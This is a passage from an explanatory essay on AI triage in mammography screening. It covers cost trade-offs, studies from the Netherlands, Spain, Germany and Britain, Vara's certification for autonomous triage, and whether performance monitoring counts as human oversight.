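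These results come from a simulation in which every confident AI decision was final. All the cancers in the data had been found at screening, so the simulation could not count cancers that both radiologists had missed. Leibig and colleagues designed the rule for one of two readers. In practice, they wanted the software to prepare a normal report that a radiologist could still reject.

### What a missed cancer costs

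The right place for the lower threshold depends on what a mistake costs. In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025) compared three strategies for a healthcare organisation: radiologists read everything, AI reads everything, or AI reads first and delegates some cases to radiologists. Their model included the costs of the software, radiologists' time, follow-up tests and lawsuits, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *AI-human task-sharing could cut mammography screening costs by up to 30%*.

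A simplified calculation shows how the choice works. Let *p* be the chance that a woman with a given score has cancer, *a* the share of cancers that a radiologist finds, and *M* the cost of missing one. Reading her mammogram is then worth *paM* on average. It costs *r* for the radiologist's time, plus *F* for a false alarm, which happens to a share *b* of healthy women. The cheaper choice is to leave the mammogram unread if

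*paM* < *r* + (1 − *p*)*bF*.

Suppose a reading costs €10, a false alarm €100 and a missed cancer €50,000. If a radiologist finds 80 per cent of cancers and recalls 3 per cent of the healthy women whose mammograms she reads, she should read any mammogram with more than about a 1 in 3,100 chance of cancer.

Now take 100,000 women, 500 of whom have cancer. The AI confidently clears 60 per cent of the healthy women and 2 per cent of those with cancer, and a radiologist reads the rest. If the AI had to decide every case, it would find 75 per cent of cancers and recall 3 per cent of healthy women:

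| | Mammograms read | False alarms | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads all | 100,000 | 2,985 | 100 |
| Deferral | 40,290 | 1,194 | 108 |
| AI reads all | 0 | 2,985 | 125 |

Deferral saves nearly 60,000 readings and 1,800 false alarms, but misses eight more cancers. The best strategy changes with the price of those cancers and with how common cancer is. Total costs in millions of euros are:

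| Women with cancer | Cost of a missed cancer | Radiologist reads all | Deferral | AI reads all | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | €10,000 | 2.30 | 1.60 | 1.55 | AI |
| 500 | €50,000 | 6.30 | 5.92 | 6.55 | Deferral |
| 500 | €150,000 | 16.30 | 16.72 | 19.05 | Radiologist |
| 5,000 | €50,000 | 51.29 | 54.54 | 62.79 | Radiologist |

In the second row, about 1 in 6,000 of the women the AI clears has cancer, which is below the limit of 1 in 3,100. In the last row, 1 in 571 of the women the same software clears has cancer, which is above the limit, so a radiologist should read their mammograms. A threshold that suits a screening programme may therefore be wrong for a clinic whose patients have found a lump.

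These prices are invented, but the pattern fits what Ahsen told his university. He expects delegation to work best where breast cancer is rare or moderately common, and sees a case for relying more on radiologists where it is common. In a test on data from an AI contest held in 2016 and 2017, delegation cost 17.5 to 30.1 per cent less than having radiologists read every mammogram.

Ahsen and colleagues give litigation as their example of the cost of a missed cancer. The hospital bears that cost, which may be far smaller than the harm to the woman, who could lose years of her life. A hospital that considered only its own costs might rationally choose the first row of the table when its patients would choose the second or third.

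A British model shows that savings can outweigh a small difference in health in such a comparison. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* found that replacing both readers with AI saved £160 per woman, compared with £31 for replacing one. Replacing both also produced a smaller health gain than replacing one, by 0.0001 quality-adjusted life years per woman, or less than an hour in full health. At £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, that difference is worth £2, so replacing both was more cost-effective.

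Other models give different results, largely because they are based on different assumptions about the software. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI alone missed fewer cancers than double reading (85 compared with 144) but cost more because it caused many false alarms. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, using AI alone for mammograms with low scores and one reader for the rest saved the most money on screening but halved the gain in health.

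### A Dutch study that measured the AI's uncertainty

Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and her colleagues tested deferral on 41,469 Dutch screening examinations from 2003 to 2018. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that the 15,522 women had 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

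The AI, made by ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a probability of malignancy and a measure of how uncertain that probability was. If the AI was certain, it cleared or recalled the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read her mammogram as usual.

Verboom's team compared eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the average probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region. For a probability *p*, entropy is

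*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 50 per cent, and falls to 0.33 at 10 per cent and 0.06 at 1 per cent. Because it depends only on *p*, setting a limit on entropy is much like setting two thresholds on a score. The measure of certainty therefore also comes from the same calculation as the answer, so a network can be badly wrong about an image and still have low entropy.

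The AI was certain about 38 per cent of the examinations, which would have spared both radiologists from reading them. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) gives these results per 1,000 examinations:

| | Double reading | Deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI's area under the curve was 0.96 on examinations where it was certain and 0.87 where it was uncertain. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to be in the uncertain group. But Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain examinations. Deferral gives radiologists cases that they also find hard. They can still contribute, but a programme should not assume that they will read a difficult mammogram correctly.

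This study was also a simulation. It used radiologists' assessments from years when they read every mammogram, so it doesn't show how well they would do if most of the mammograms they read were difficult.

Allegretto describes the one cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed under this rule. The AI gave a 52-year-old woman's mammogram a score of 30, with enough certainty that the rule would have cleared her. The first radiologist also saw nothing, but the second noticed specks of calcium, and the woman turned out to have ductal carcinoma in situ.

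At the high end of the scale, the Dutch rule let the AI recall women on its own. Applied Radiology reports that the AI would make the recall decision for "nearly 20% of women", presumably meaning women who were recalled, since the AI decided 38 per cent of all examinations. Nobody could tell these women what was wrong with their image until a radiologist opened it at the follow-up appointment. AJMC quotes the researchers suggesting a more cautious version, in which the AI alone handles only examinations with low scores and high certainty.

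Verboom thinks some women may one day go home without a radiologist having looked at their mammogram, but "we're not there yet," she said in RSNA's announcement of the study.

### A Spanish trial

Researchers in Córdoba have since tried the low-score version on women attending screening between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, examinations that Transpara classified as low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Among 31,301 women, radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000.

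OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial as paired, meaning the same examinations went through both strategies. This design is strong because the women in the two arms cannot differ.

However, the gain in detection does not show that leaving some mammograms unread was harmless. Unread mammograms cannot add to the number of cancers found, so the whole increase must have come from the AI's help with the mammograms that radiologists did read. A programme could use that help and still have radiologists read every mammogram. To judge whether leaving some unread did harm, we need to know how many cancers radiologists would have found in them.

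Several studies suggest that AI triage would miss 2 to 3 per cent of the cancers normally found at screening. The figure was 2 per cent in PRAIM's control group, and Leibig and colleagues set their main threshold at 3 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which AI triage could have cut reading by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the cancers.

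### The first certificate for unread mammograms

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that it had received European certification for "autonomous triage" in breast screening. If the software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it may report that result without a radiologist reading the images. At least one radiologist must read each remaining examination. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* adds that the certificate covers organised screening only, so a doctor could not use autonomous triage for a woman with symptoms.

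The system was assessed by a notified body, an organisation authorised to check products against EU law. Vara has not said which one. The certificate allows Vara to offer the mode across Europe, but each country's guidelines determine whether a programme may use it. In a post on its website, Vara wrote that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow".

Vara credits the certificate largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. For each screening site, ATMON sets the operating point, the threshold below which examinations count as clearly normal. It tracks changes in the mammography machines, software faults and daily performance indicators. The Next Web reports that ATMON also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every examination.

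Vara presents PRAIM as an important part of its evidence. The Next Web objects that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous triage. The objection is correct, but The Next Web is wrong that the study lacks Vara's figure of 461,818 women, which is the number Eisemann and colleagues analysed.

PRAIM still provides direct evidence about what unread screening would miss. Radiologists read the 262,055 tagged examinations across both groups and found 45 cancers. But the only result for a programme without those readings comes from the simulated scenario described earlier, and PRAIM could not show whether ATMON detects a fault in time.

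The software's makers also released ten updates and replaced the AI models three times during PRAIM, so the count of 45 cancers covers several versions. MedTech Dive notes that Vara paid for a large study of its system.

Vara had earlier received certification for its AI as an independent second reader and credited PRAIM with making that approval possible too. PRAIM did not test that use either, because two radiologists read each examination.

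Leibig and colleagues, several of whom worked for Vara, were more cautious in 2022. They wrote that developers should test such systems thoroughly before letting them make decisions automatically, and that only prospective studies could show how radiologists respond. PRAIM provided such evidence for AI-supported reading. The Córdoba trial comes closer to testing screening in which some mammograms go unread, but it used software from a competitor of Vara.

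### Replacing only the second reader

A programme can save a great deal of work and still have a person read every mammogram. A British trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), tests two ways to do this. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), gives its size as "nearly 700,000 women". The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 at about 30 centres.

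The researchers assign each clinic day at random to one of three arrangements. In the first, two people read each mammogram as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers the first reader may have missed. In the third, the AI's score determines whether one person or two read the mammogram, as in MASAI. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration, where another expert or a panel decides.

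The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) states that at least one person reads every mammogram in all three groups, and that at least two people make the final decisions about cancer detection. Women can opt out of having AI analyse their images, but those who take part do not learn which group they are in.

According to the trial's ISRCTN entry, the researchers want to know whether AI support finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women without adding more than two recalls per 1,000. They will also compare AI systems from different companies and record how readers' performance varies with experience and time on task. Recruitment was due to run from May 2026 to November 2028, and the researchers plan to count interval cancers for three years after screening, so full results will not be available before the end of 2031.

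EDITH has no group with unread mammograms. The readings each arrangement requires show how much that restriction costs:

| Arrangement | Readings per 100 women |
|---|---|
| Double reading | 200 |
| One reader for lower scores, two for high scores (MASAI) | 115 |
| AI as second reader | 100 |
| Low scores unread, two readers for the rest, at PRAIM's tag rate | 87 |
| Low scores unread, two readers for the rest (Córdoba) | 73 |
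| Low scores unread, one reader for the rest, at PRAIM's tag rate | 43 |

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the reading work. A programme that used Vara's tag to leave some examinations unread, but kept two readers for the others, would save only 13 more readings per 100 women than this. To save much more, it would also need to drop the second reader for suspicious examinations, or leave more examinations unread. The case for leaving mammograms unread is therefore weaker in a programme that could first adopt AI as a second reader.

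### The case for leaving mammograms unread

Radiologists find very few cancers for the time they spend on examinations that Vara tagged as normal. In PRAIM, they found one cancer in every 5,800 of these examinations. With two readers and an average of 39 seconds per reading, that is about 126 hours of work per cancer, compared with less than three hours on the other examinations. Eisemann and colleagues measured these times only in Vara's viewer, but a difference this large would remain even if the times were considerably off.

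Those readings also did harm, because nearly all the recalls they led to were false alarms. It is also hard to stay attentive when reading mammograms that almost never show cancer. A radiologist who read 5,000 of them a year might not find a single cancer. If she also knew that the software had classified them as normal, her reading might be much less of a safeguard than it appears.

In a country without enough radiologists, requiring one to read every mammogram may leave women waiting a long time for results or not being screened at all. Ahsen suggests that relying heavily on AI could therefore work well in developing countries. A woman there would reasonably prefer a good AI reading to none.

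### The case against

A tiny risk for each woman adds up across a country. Vara says its software is used for more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, although The Next Web found lower figures in other company documents. If radiologists left all the tagged examinations among these unread, and PRAIM's rates held, they would find about 24 fewer cancers a month, or nearly 300 a year. Some of those cancers would never have caused harm and others would be found at the next screening, but for the rest the delay could matter a great deal.

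A programme can keep AI's safety net and also have radiologists read the tagged examinations. In PRAIM, the safety net alone led to 204 diagnoses elsewhere in the AI group, ten times as many as radiologists found among that group's tagged examinations. Defenders of leaving tagged examinations unread can cite those 204 diagnoses as support only if a programme lacks the resources to do both.

When no radiologist reads a mammogram, nobody can explain the result either. Suppose the software clears a fourth woman, Disa, who finds a lump a year later and asks why nobody saw it. No radiologist had looked at her images. A radiologist can open them now and say whether the cancer was visible, but not why the software gave them a low score.

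Removing the radiologist takes away little explanation, because a woman with a normal result rarely gets much of one. Radiologists who clear a mammogram record that they saw nothing suspicious, and a good letter could tell Disa how often women with her score turn out to have cancer. But she does lose a person who examined her case and can answer for it, and Danish respondents ranked having such a person above explainability. Wadden's defence of black-box AI does not cover her case, because it requires a clinician to examine the same images.

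The GDPR right to information mainly concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, so Disa might be able to claim an explanation that Carin, whose mammogram a radiologist read, could not. It is uncertain whether a normal screening result counts as such a decision.

Applied Radiology notes that many women still prefer to have at least one radiologist review their mammogram. A programme that lets AI read mammograms alone could offer women the choice of a human reading. EDITH lets women refuse AI by telephone, by email or at the appointment, and such a programme could take requests in the same way. If few women asked for a human reading, offering it would cost little.

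### Whether monitoring is human oversight

Vara claims that ATMON provides "the continuous human oversight" that the EU AI Act will require. The Act's duties for medical devices start in August 2028, so nobody has yet had to decide whether ATMON is enough. Monitoring can let a person stop the system when it performs badly, which is one meaning of human oversight. Human oversight can also mean that a person can correct a particular decision, which monitoring cannot provide because no one sees Disa's mammogram in time to disagree.

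Vara compares its system to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilot. But a pilot watching the instruments can take over before anything goes wrong, whereas a radiologist who takes over after an ATMON warning protects only the women screened later, unless she also re-reads the images of those already cleared. Vara's announcement does not mention re-reading them.

Monitoring gives more protection the sooner it can detect a fault. A sudden change in the number of mammograms tagged as normal would be noticeable within weeks, just as a change in the number of alerts would be for the lung clot software.

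Missed cancers are harder to notice. A typical PRAIM site found about 12 cancers a month among some 2,000 women, and that number often varies by three or four. If a fault made the software clear half of the mammograms showing cancer without a radiologist reading them, the drop in detections would be noticeable in the second month. If it cleared one in ten, the site would need about 32 months of figures before the drop exceeded ordinary variation. Interval cancers would add evidence, but they also take years to appear.

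Combining data from many sites helps reveal a fault they all share, as they might after a software update. With 250,000 screenings a month, a one-tenth drop in the number of cancers found would be visible within a month. Combining data would not help reveal a problem at a single clinic with an unusual machine, or in a small group of women for whom the software works badly.

Radiologists could also read a random tenth of the examinations that the software clears. At one site, this would find about one cancer every four years, too few to reveal anything. Across 250,000 screenings a month, it would find two or three a month, and a rise to seven would be a clear warning. The programme would keep nine tenths of the time saved on those examinations, and some of the people overseeing the software would still look at mammograms it had cleared.
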